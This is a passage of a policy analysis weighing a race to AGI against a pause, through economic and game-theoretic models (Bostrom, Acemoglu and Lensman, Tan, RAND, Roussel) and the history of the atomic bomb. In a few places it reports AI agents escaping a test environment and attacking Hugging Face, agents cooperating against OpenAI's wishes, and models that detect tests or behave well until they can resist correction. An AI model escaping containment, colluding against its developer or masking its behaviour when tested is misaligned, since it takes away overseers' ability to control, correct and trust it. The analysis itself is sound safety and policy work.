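The models also place all the danger of AI at launch. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test environment, so a system can do harm before anyone decides to release it. A more capable system might escape during the pause in which researchers hoped to make it safe, in which case hurrying to AGI would also bring the danger sooner.

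Rivals make it harder to pause after racing to AGI. A leading company can pause until a competitor catches up, but Bostrom notes that the current leaders are only a few months ahead. A four-month lead would cover the fastest period of safety research but not the useful year after it. If racing also made rivals hurry, the country might reach AGI with no time left to pause.

### When future generations count

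Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. Those interests might justify risking humanity's survival, because these people will otherwise die within decades. He leaves the analysis of future generations for later work, and he says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

If future people count as much as present ones, deaths during a delay matter far less than extinction, which would prevent all later lives. The main danger of waiting is then that something else might destroy humanity first. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder that weighs this danger against the safety gained by waiting. In it, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the yearly risk of destruction from other causes.

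Suppose that risk is 0.1% a year, superintelligence starts with a 50% chance of causing extinction, and research cuts that chance by 10% a year. If future people count too, the best delay is about 38 years, which leaves a risk of about 1% at launch, compared with 9 years and 19% if only present people count. In 2003 Bostrom showed that when future people count, even very long delays could in theory be best if they made extinction less likely.

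The result depends on how dangerous the world would be without superintelligence. In *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 survey of a debate about pausing AI, Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. But he thinks that without AI there is at least a 50% chance that people will be dead or in steep decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. If we treat that 50% as the chance of extinction and spread it evenly over the century, the yearly risk is 0.7%, and the best delay in the same example falls from 38 years to about 20. People could recover from a steep decline, so this probably understates the best delay.

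### Adopting AI one sector at a time

A very different model, in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), leads to a much slower schedule. Its economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, and if it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back.

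Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. If the chance of disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt AI first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and expand to the others as confidence grows. In an example where half the sectors can't switch back from AI and the damage is one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years.

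More surprisingly, full adoption takes almost 60 years if the new technology's growth rate is 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth makes an irreversible mistake worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future so productive that a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

This conflicts with Bostrom's result, in which greater benefits from superintelligence usually justify an earlier launch. In his model, the most anyone can lose is the life they would have had anyway, however powerful the AI is, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's model the possible loss grows with the technology's power. They also measure output rather than lifespans, so they don't count people who die waiting for a cure.

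Neither model closely matches the choice between racing and restraint. Schools can adopt AI before hospitals do, but a superintelligence that escapes won't stay in the sector that adopted it. Acemoglu and Lensman also leave out foreign rivals. Their work applies better to how quickly a country should use AI than to how quickly it should build more capable systems, and a country could adopt AI slowly while still developing it quickly. They do show that companies will adopt AI too quickly if other people bear much of the damage, which is a reason not to let competition set the pace.

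Their most important assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only through use, and often reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 1 each year but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 each year. Its expected value in the first year is −0.2 (1 − 0.3 × 4), so nobody should use it if there is no prospect of learning. But if a year of use reveals whether the system is harmful, and people can withdraw it if it is, there is a 70% chance of a second year worth 1. If that year counts for 0.9 as much as the first, the trial is worth 0.43 overall (−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7).

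The calculation depends on people being able to withdraw the system. If they can't, Gans finds that learning through use should make an optimist more cautious, though it can still give a pessimist a reason to try the system on a small scale. He has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, where people can learn from a bad year and respond. After a permanent loss of control, they would learn too late to respond.

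### Pauses that never end

Waiting has option value only if people can later decide to go ahead. Matthew Barnett, whose argument Alexander summarizes, points out that some temporary bans have become permanent, including those on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering. Regulation can have a similar effect without a ban. Building nuclear plants stayed legal in the United States, but until 2023 no company there finished a reactor ordered after the mid-1970s, partly because of strict regulation.

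Bostrom describes how a pause might keep getting extended even if everyone wanted it to end eventually. A swimmer who has decided to enter cold water may keep putting it off for another minute. Similarly, officials facing a risky launch might always prefer to wait another year, and younger officials who have more time to wait might replace them before they act. He considers this more likely under a single international authority than among competitors, who would have reasons to end the delay.

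In the worked example, if the AI is safe but the country never launches it, the country gets 36 instead of 90. A 10% chance of a permanent ban is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting. This result assumes that a world without such AI is worth only 40. If it is worth 60, waiting is still better until the chance of a ban reaches about 37%. The objection is therefore much stronger for people who think humanity will do badly without superintelligence.

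Alexander doubts that any pause could last forever. Computers and training methods keep improving, so eventually people might be able to train dangerous AI on a laptop, and few governments would police every laptop. He expects a treaty to fail because countries refuse to sign it or break it, rather than because it creates a world dictatorship. In the forecasting tool he used, even very strict limits on computing power delayed AI only from 2040 to 2070. He is not entirely reassured, because California has blocked a lot of housing without a police state, and AI might be blocked for a long time in the same way.

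Making a pause less likely to break down can make it more likely to never end, and vice versa. Strict worldwide enforcement prevents cheating but leaves nowhere for development to continue if the authorities become too cautious. An expiry date would help to prevent a permanent ban, but AI might still be dangerous when the ban expired. If a ban lasted too long, living people could at least lift it.

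### A sudden jump when limits end

Another objection is that a pause could make later progress more dangerous. Chips would keep improving while companies weren't allowed to train larger models. When the pause ended, the companies could use all that improvement at once, and AI might become much more capable before anyone had studied the steps in between. People call the unused capacity an overhang.

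The possible size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, the same budget would pay for a training run four times as large after a five-year pause. If researchers also kept finding better algorithms that cut the necessary computation by a factor of three each year, the combined effect would be nearly a thousandfold (4 × 3⁵ = 972). A halt that limits only training therefore creates a far greater risk of a jump than one that also limits research, as Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would.

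AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for similar jumps elsewhere and found no clear examples. A discussion of the post identifies land speed records as a partial case, but the catch-up didn't last. The lack of clear examples is some evidence against the objection, though AI may be unusual. A reply to AI Impacts suggests that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause. AI may depend more on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper for other reasons even during a pause.

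*Cruxes for overhang*, also on the AI Impacts blog, considers whether a company that resumed larger training runs would return to its old rate of progress or catch up to where it would otherwise have been. The author expects something in between. If companies only returned to the old rate, capabilities would not jump. A government could also raise the limits in steps, so researchers could study each new level of capability before companies went further. This would be difficult if a rival were catching up, because the government would face pressure to remove the limits all at once.

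Even a large jump might not make the pause a mistake. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a jump could make a pause less useful without making it harmful overall. Five years of safety research followed by a jump could still be better than no extra research. The author also thinks a pause would slow chip development by reducing demand from AI companies. One commenter found this implausible because people also buy chips for video games and running existing models. A pause on training would probably reduce demand somewhat, but a government that wanted to prevent a jump shouldn't rely on that.

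### Using up a lead too early

A country with a lead can use it to be cautious at any time, but only once unless it pulls ahead again. Keeping the lead therefore preserves the option to pause later, and a pause today might use up the lead before it is most valuable. Alexander describes a "surgical pause" to avoid this. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West would stop then and use almost the whole two years for safety.

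Perhaps nobody will know when dangerous AI is about to arrive or how large the lead is. A government that waits for the perfect moment to pause could miss it, especially if AI is speeding up its own development. The government could also lose its lead to theft before using any of it for safety. A shorter early pause might be better than a longer one that comes too late.

Pausing early is also politically risky. Bostrom warns that people might decide the pause was pointless and refuse another when they really needed it. This was a more serious worry in 2023, when campaigners were asking for a six-month pause and AI agents could do very little. After the July attack, a government would find it much easier to explain why it was stopping. Parrack estimates that the United States could use its greater computing power to rebuild its lead, which would also make a pause less damaging, provided China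 doesn't obtain many more chips in the meantime.

### What people would learn

All these calculations assume that people learn something by waiting, but Fisher notes that postponing a decision has no option value if they don't. This is a problem for an immediate halt if safety researchers need more capable models than they already have.

Participants in the debate that Alexander surveyed disagreed about whether alignment research was useful before there were advanced models to study. Nora Belrose argued that this early work had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan replied that some of it had been right and had anticipated the direction of later work. Both had a point, but models have improved a great deal since 2023. Amodei, who thought a pause then would have taught researchers little, now thinks they could learn a lot from an extra year or two.

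A halt to training larger models wouldn't stop research on existing ones. Researchers could still investigate why the July agents cooperated against OpenAI's wishes, or test whether a new training method made similar agents more honest. Companies could also protect their model weights, and governments could train inspectors and work out how to verify an agreement, all without better models. But the next generation of AI might still behave differently from the current one.

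Suppose, in the worked example, a year spent studying existing models would reveal 40% of dangers, while a year spent studying a more capable model would reveal 80%. Only the second figure is above the 65% needed to make waiting worthwhile, so the country would have a reason to build the more capable model but not release it. A dangerous model might escape during the study. With these numbers, building and studying the model is still better than launching at once if a dangerous model has less than about a 19% chance of escaping. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, and OpenAI's failure to contain weaker agents in July suggests it may not be small.

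AI systems can also make the evidence misleading. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every year without a disaster is a reason to be more confident that AI is safe. But a misaligned system might behave well until it was powerful enough to resist correction, and frontier models can already often detect when they are being tested. Years of good behavior would then be weak evidence that AI was safe. Waiting would have much value only if researchers could look inside the systems or run tests the systems couldn't detect.

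A government can also prepare to stop without stopping yet. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep governments' options open. MIRI's proposed "off switch" is one example. Building it would use up much less of a country's lead than a halt would, and the country could keep developing AI in the meantime. But the switch would be useful only if a government were willing to use it. Bostrom makes a similar point about safety tests, which are worth much less if the people in charge would launch the system whatever the results. A government that plans to rely on such tests should decide beforehand which results would make it stop, because agreeing on that will be harder once a rival is close.

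## How a rival's reaction changes the comparison

A government deciding how long to wait and its rival each have to guess what the other will do. The four-case table leaves this out. It sorts rivals by whether they would exploit restraint and treats that as fixed, but a rival's conduct depends partly on what it expects the government to do.

Suppose AI developed at racing speed has an even chance of being uncontrollable, and the rival has a 60% chance of exploiting restraint. With the table's numbers, racing has an expected regret of 18 and restraint has 23, so the country should race. Then suppose the country offers to open its data centers to inspectors, which lowers the chance of exploitation to 40%. Racing now has an expected regret of 27 and restraint has 17, so the country should hold back, even though the chance that AI is uncontrollable hasn't changed.

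A pause by the leader might tempt a rival to speed up and try to take the lead. The rival might instead relax because nobody is about to overtake it, or be forced to slow down because it had been copying the leader's AI models. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has several models of these reactions, which differ on whether fear of a catastrophe can stop a race.

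### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than one in two. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does better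 by racing whatever its rival does, so no amount of trust would justify holding back.

Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, "The Manhattan Trap" grants the racers' assumption that superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, and it warns of war, loss of control and a takeover by whoever commands the system. It argues that these dangers are worse if the assumption is true, because a system able to defeat every army would frighten rivals more and do more harm if it escaped. Rivals might not attack a country if they believed they could still win the race, but then the race would be close and that country might lose.

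These dangers don't always make restraint rational. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. It considers all these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. In the example, the 20% is fixed. If American restraint made China less likely to build, and that lowered the risk below 10%, the United States would hold back.

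Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, show what decides which dilemma two countries face. Each country chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability *x* of finishing first, which is below one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

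*(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c*

The left side is what a country gains, on average, from a better chance of coming first. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, that gain is 20.

*One country's payoffs with these values*

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither accelerates** | 60 | 60 |
| **It accelerates alone** | 70 | 50 |
| **Only its rival accelerates** | 30 | 10 |
| **Both accelerate** | 50 | 30 |

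If the damage from accelerating is 10, the country does better by accelerating whatever the rival does. If the damage is 30, accelerating alone leaves the country worse off than mutual restraint, so the two are in a trust dilemma. In both cases, once the rival has accelerated, the country gains 20 by following, because in the model the full damage occurs as soon as one country accelerates and a second adds none.

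Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose each round whether to accelerate, until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This threat deters less when AGI is likely to arrive soon, because a country that accelerates first has less to lose in later rounds. The benefits countries collect before AGI arrives have a weight of 9 if each round has a 10% chance of producing it, but only 1 if the chance is 50%.

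*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely a catastrophe has to be before the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. If winning is worth *W* more than a world where nobody builds superintelligence, and doom is worth *D* less, the change comes at a probability of

*W / (W + D)*

The threshold probability of doom is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. One commenter noted that leaders who expect superintelligence to keep them alive might value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

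The formula leaves out how bad losing the race would be, because a country can't lose to a rival that has paused. The author concludes that fear of losing can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but the fear still raises how much trust a country needs before it should pause. Suppose doom has a 20% chance and is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should pause when it sees more than a 44% chance that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, that threshold rises to 71%. People who dread Chinese dominance can therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race and still have good reason to race if they doubt that China will pause.

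### How competitors bargain away safety

Countries also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this choice. Each of several teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

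If *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each settles on a safety level of

*s = μ / (e × n)*

or on full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Suppose *μ* is 1. Two teams with maximum enmity choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. If their enmity falls by half, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. With five teams at maximum enmity, the risk is 80%.

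Knowing more about a rival can make the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows it is only just ahead has a strong reason to cut precautions, while one that is unsure may be more careful than it needs to be. This complicates the design of inspections, which can reassure a team that its rival has stopped but could also speed up the race by showing that the rival is two months behind.

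The severity of a disaster restrains these teams. They take more care when enmity is low, meaning that the gap between winning and losing is small compared with the harm from a disaster. A careful team is less likely to finish first, but everyone is safer if it does.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In his model, two players are about to deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the game. The AGI is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It is safe with probability *π*, and if it isn't, each player suffers a loss of *D*. The player that comes second gets a share *S* of the value. The expected payoffs are

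*deploying first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*coming second = SπV − (1 − π)D*

A player deploys if the first line is larger than the second. The term (1 − *π*)*D*, the expected damage from a catastrophe, appears in both, so it cancels. What remains is

*V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]*

The size of the catastrophe has dropped out. But deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the payoff from deploying first is above zero, which requires

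*V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]*

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect a loss. Suppose the AGI has a 0.5 chance of being safe, deployment costs 10 and the loser gets no share.

*Value above which each condition holds*

| | Catastrophe costs each player 200 | Catastrophe costs each player 400 |
|---|---|---|
| **A player deploys to avoid coming second** | 20 | 20 |
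| **Deployment pays for that player** | 220 | 420 |
| **Deployment pays for both players together** | 420 | 820 |

If the AGI is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth −200, deploying first has an expected payoff of −60 and coming second has one of −100, so the player deploys. Making the catastrophe twice as bad lowers both payoffs by 100 and doesn't change the choice.

In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that doesn't launch a first strike avoids the war, so its payoff for waiting is 0 rather than −100. It would strike only if the prize were worth more than 220, or 420 if the war were twice as destructive, so a larger disaster is a stronger deterrent.

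The size of an AI catastrophe can even encourage racing if a player thinks its own system would be safer than the rival's. Tan calls the extra incentive the "saviour premium". It is the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in safety:

*D × (own chance of success − rival's chance of success)*

Suppose a player gives itself a 50% chance of success and its rival 48%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 200, the premium is 4, and the minimum value at which the player deploys falls from 20 to 12. If the loss is 400, the premium is 8 and the minimum falls to 4. If the chances differ by five points and the loss is 200, the player would deploy an AGI worth nothing to keep the rival from deploying first. Both players can reason this way, although at most one can be right about being safer.

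Tan also expects that a limited disaster would do little to slow the race, because it would mainly change people's estimate of *D*. The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack partly supports him. Within about two months, the heads of three leading companies called for a slowdown, but the measures taken so far are small. However, a disaster can also change what each side expects the other to do, which Tan's model holds fixed.

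### When waiting is not futile

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys at once and with the same risk. Waiting then prevents nothing. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *r*, and that otherwise neither does and both get 0. With the numbers above, a player should deploy only if the AGI is worth more than

*20 + (1 − r) × D*

*Value above which a player deploys*

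| Chance that the rival deploys if the player waits | Catastrophe costs 200 | Catastrophe costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 20 | 20 |
| **90%** | 40 | 60 |
| **50%** | 120 | 220 |
| **0%** | 220 | 420 |

The size of the catastrophe matters again if the rival might not deploy, or if waiting would make deployment safer. If the rival would deploy a year later with a 60% chance of success rather than 50%, the player's threshold for deploying first is 60 when a catastrophe means a loss of 200, and 100 when it means a loss of 400. Tan's model includes a formula in which safety improves with time, but his thresholds compare the two payoffs at a single moment, so they leave out any improvement from waiting.

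Tan defends the assumption by arguing that Abraham and colleagues study countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas his players are already in one. He allows an exception: if reliable monitoring showed that the rival couldn't deploy for a long time, the leader could ignore the pressure and wait until deployment was worthwhile in itself. This exception may describe the United States today better than the rule does, since estimates put Chinese models roughly four to nine months behind American ones and neither country has a superintelligence ready to deploy. Near the end of a race, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a country that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

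Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. The first would make anyone who deploys an uncertified system forfeit money held by a third party. To align a private decision with both players' interests, the forfeit would have to be twice the loss each would suffer in the catastrophe, or 400 in the example. Tan concedes that nobody could post enough to cover global ruin. The second remedy is to share the prize, and in the example the loser would have to get about 48% of it. Companies in one country might accept such rules from their government, but the United States and China have no authority above them to collect a forfeit or divide the gains. Nobody could force the winner to keep a promise to share superintelligence, either.

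### When a pause serves a country's own interest

Edward Roussel and six colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a purely selfish state could want a moratorium. Their model has four variables: how far ahead one state is, how much better it is to win than to lose, how bad a loss of control would be, and how uncertain the path to superintelligence is. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to maximize safety, with no risk if it wins. A state that pauses moves more slowly but can still win.

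That last feature separates the model from Tan's. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale), a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of finishing first. The total risk of catastrophe is then about 12%, compared with 15% if both race. Because pausing reduces the risk even when the rival keeps racing, the severity of a catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison.

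Under these conditions, the cost of losing control, *C*, is how much worse a state considers a loss of control than a rival's victory, divided by how much worse it considers the rival's victory than its own. When *C* is above about 1.6, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses, and above about 8.9 it prefers to pause even if its rival races. These results change if one state starts far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both follow the same policy.

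*Four situations in the model*

| Cost of losing control | Evenly matched states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Both race ("Preemption") | Both race ("Preemption") |
| **2** | Each pauses if the other does ("Trust") | Leader pauses, laggard races ("Subversion") |
| **5** | Each pauses if the other does ("Trust") | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |
| **10** | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |

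A leader with a large lead can pause more easily because it will probably win anyway. The laggard has more reason to race, since racing against a cautious leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. But if losing control would be bad enough, the laggard pauses too, and the pause no longer depends on trust.

In the four-case table, a rival's victory is worth 30, so *C* is only 0.43 (30 / 70), and evenly matched states would both race. If the rival's dominance lasted only a decade and was worth 75, as in an earlier example, *C* would be 3 and they would be in a trust dilemma. The rival's victory would have to be worth at least 61 for mutual restraint to be stable, and about 90 for a state to pause while its rival raced. A self-interested state could therefore support a moratorium, but it would pause alone only if it thought losing to its rival would be almost as good as winning.

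These thresholds also depend on how much risk a pause removes. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, which measured only the total risk from AI. In their model, a pause carries no risk, so the whole 15% is avoidable. If a pause slowed development just as much but reduced the risk only to 10%, the threshold for stable mutual restraint would rise from 1.6 to about 6.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the model's creators, accepts that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to do more good than harm. It argues that the perceived danger is rising, so a pause may become rational sooner than people assume. It also lists several things the model leaves out, including pacing, a third policy between racing and pausing. Pacing might be rational under some conditions, but this model can't show it.

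### Why the models reach opposite conclusions

The disagreement is mostly about whether one country's restraint lowers the total risk. If a pause in Roussel and colleagues' model left the risk at 15%, the harm from a catastrophe would cancel out of the comparison, as it does in Tan's model. Even a small chance that the rival will wait would bring that harm back into Tan's comparison.

*What each model assumes about restraint*

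| Model | If one side holds back | Effect of a worse catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Armstrong and colleagues** | It may still win, and its AI is safer | More caution |
| **Abraham and colleagues** | The danger falls only if the rival also holds back | Can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma |
| **Tan** | The rival deploys at once with the same risk | None, or more haste if a player thinks itself safer |
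| ***Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*** | It may still win, with no risk | Makes a pause more attractive |

Root (2026), another RAND author, similarly concludes in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

The model that best describes a race may change as the race goes on. While both countries are far from superintelligence, either can slow down without the other finishing immediately, and researchers might use the extra time to make AI safer. Tan's assumptions become more realistic when each side has a system ready and expects the other to deploy its own within days. If the race does change in this way, governments have a better chance of agreeing to stop early than late, even though the danger will be easier to see late.

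If alignment is too hard for a few years of research to help, restraint will probably reduce the risk very little unless everyone stops. The selfish case for pausing alone is then weak however great the danger, and an agreement becomes much more important.

### Pausing from behind

*Pause from Behind Losing Heroically*, a forum post, argues that the trailing country might do better to stop first, although people usually assume the leader has to slow down first because only the leader has time to spare. If the trailing country can't win, racing only pushes the leader to hurry, and the leader's AI could kill everyone. If the trailing country visibly stops, the leader has time to be careful. The trailing country would still lose the race but would be more likely to survive.

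The argument holds only if the laggard has no chance of catching up at current speeds and the leader does not slow down enough to be overtaken. The laggard must also prefer living under the leader to an AI takeover, and second place must be worth nothing, so that the laggard gives up nothing by stopping.

The laggard can lower the risk of a takeover by stopping, even if it isn't sure that the leader will respond. If there is a 30% chance that the leader pauses too, and the leader's pause would lower the risk by 5 percentage points, stopping lowers it by 1.5 points on average. The leader can pause safely only if it can tell when the laggard resumes and is sure that the laggard couldn't catch up by restarting or by using a new technical approach.

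China doesn't fit these conditions well. A country a few months behind may still hope to win, especially if the leader pauses. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard keeps racing in the "Subversion" case because of that hope. Second-best AI is also worth a great deal to China's economy and armed forces. China could stop work on superintelligence and keep using ordinary AI, but only if someone could clearly distinguish the two.

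The United States could make China's position more hopeless by racing harder or denying it more chips, but *Pause from Behind Losing Heroically* warns that trying to do this could make the world more dangerous if China didn't stop. In May 2026 the post's author added a note largely withdrawing its argument, because AI might not advance smoothly enough for the plan to work and a short pause probably wouldn't solve alignment. The idea is still useful for negotiators because it shows that a trailing country can have a selfish reason to make the leader feel secure.

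### Restraint backed by sabotage

A country that holds back can still try to stop its rival from finishing. Rendall and colleagues cite *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that the great powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at dominating the rest. The sabotage could include a cyberattack to ruin a training run, with an attack on a data center as a last resort.

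A threat of sabotage can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, a country gets 70 for accelerating alone and 60 for mutual restraint. If sabotage would leave it with 40, it does better to hold back when the chance of sabotage is above one in three. The threat also protects a country that has already stopped, because its rival may not be able to exploit the pause. In Tan's model, a threat that halved the chance of the rival deploying would raise the value at which a player deploys from 20 to 120.

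Katzke and Futerman consider an attack by a rival one of the main dangers of a race. The rival would have to strike before the superintelligence was finished, since afterward it might be too late. It might also convince itself, perhaps wrongly, that a cyberattack or a conventional strike would lead only to a limited war, which would make attacking more tempting. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

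Deterrence by sabotage works only if each side can recognize a forbidden project in time, damage it badly enough and avoid attacking by mistake. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in 2025 that the scheme needed changes before it would meet the conditions for deterrence. Rapid self-improvement would make those conditions harder to meet. If a project could go from ordinary AI to superintelligence in weeks, a rival that waited for clear evidence might wait too long, while one that attacked on weak evidence could start a war over a commercial model. Sabotage might delay a reckless rival, but relying on it in place of an agreement is dangerous.

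### Whether China would believe an offer

In a trust dilemma, each side's reading of the other's motives can decide the result. The Chinese commentators Qi interviewed for the Global Times thought that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said Americans expect other countries to treat them as they would treat those countries. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson criticized "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition" but called for all parties to develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit.

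A state newspaper's choice of experts doesn't show what Chinese leaders think in private. But the suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants to slow down and also restrict China's access to chips. In an earlier essay quoted by Katzke and Futerman, he wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and looked forward to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman argue that such language gives China and Russia good reason to fear an American project. Even with their payoffs, which make mutual restraint by far the best result, a Chinese official who saw only a 5% chance that the United States would really hold back would favor racing.

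China's aims may also differ from those these models assume. A reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* objected that the race to superintelligence is mostly an American idea, and that Chinese policy concentrates on spreading cheap AI models and using AI in industry. Abraham and colleagues mention a similar possibility. If this is true, American restraint would be less risky than the models imply, because China wouldn't be trying to exploit it. An American race could then create the rival it was meant to defeat, by convincing China that superintelligence was worth pursuing.

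Inspections could help because each side could check what the other was doing without trusting its motives. A promise alone would be much weaker. The Soviet Union secretly made biological weapons after signing a ban on them. But inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying may also learn military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this tradeoff the main reason arms control is so rare.

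Katzke and Futerman think the conflict between inspection and secrecy is manageable for superintelligence, because a project to build it would look different from most civilian AI work and the economy wouldn't yet depend on it. Countries could also keep the computers that train such systems separate from those the military uses. This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. AI already speeds up AI research, so inspectors would also have to watch how companies used ordinary models. That would put more of each country's secrets at risk and make it harder to agree on inspections.

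## What earlier arms races show about the two mistakes

During the Second World War and the Cold War, American leaders chose several times between building a dangerous weapon quickly and holding back, each time guessing at a rival's plans. Historians now know much of what those rivals were doing, so we can estimate whether the other choice would have been better, and by how much, although nobody can observe what would have followed from it.

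### A bomb that might set fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, physicists under Robert Oppenheimer were working out how to build nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that the explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth. The heat might start nuclear fusion in the air or the sea, and if the reaction kept itself going, it would spread around the world and kill everyone. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

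The project went ahead while the physicists checked. Their calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that a runaway reaction was impossible, because the burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction produced it.

In a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) found nothing in the physicists' analysis that could produce such a figure. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, suggested that Compton had made it up. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. But Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure,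 because he never corrected Buck. Even if he did, the interview and the memoir are recollections from more than a decade later, so they are weak evidence of how anyone reasoned in 1942.

The threshold is still interesting because it is so strict. Suppose building the bomb lowered the chance of a Nazi victory by 10 percentage points. Someone who would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of extinction for that reduction must consider extinction about 33,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory (0.1 / 0.000003). If they instead considered a Nazi victory 70% as bad as extinction, the ratio the four-case table uses for a rival's dominance and a loss of control, they should accept a risk of up to 7%.

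Compton's dilemma was also less real than it seemed, because Germany wasn't close to a bomb. In June 1942 its leaders decided against a large project, mainly because it would have taken three or four years and the war economy needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Belfield, in *Are you really in a race?*, calls the American project a mistaken race that may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what the Allies knew. German scientists had discovered fission, and Germany took a key step toward a working reactor three months before the United States. But he adds that signs of American work slightly sped up the German program, so the race made the feared outcome a little more likely.

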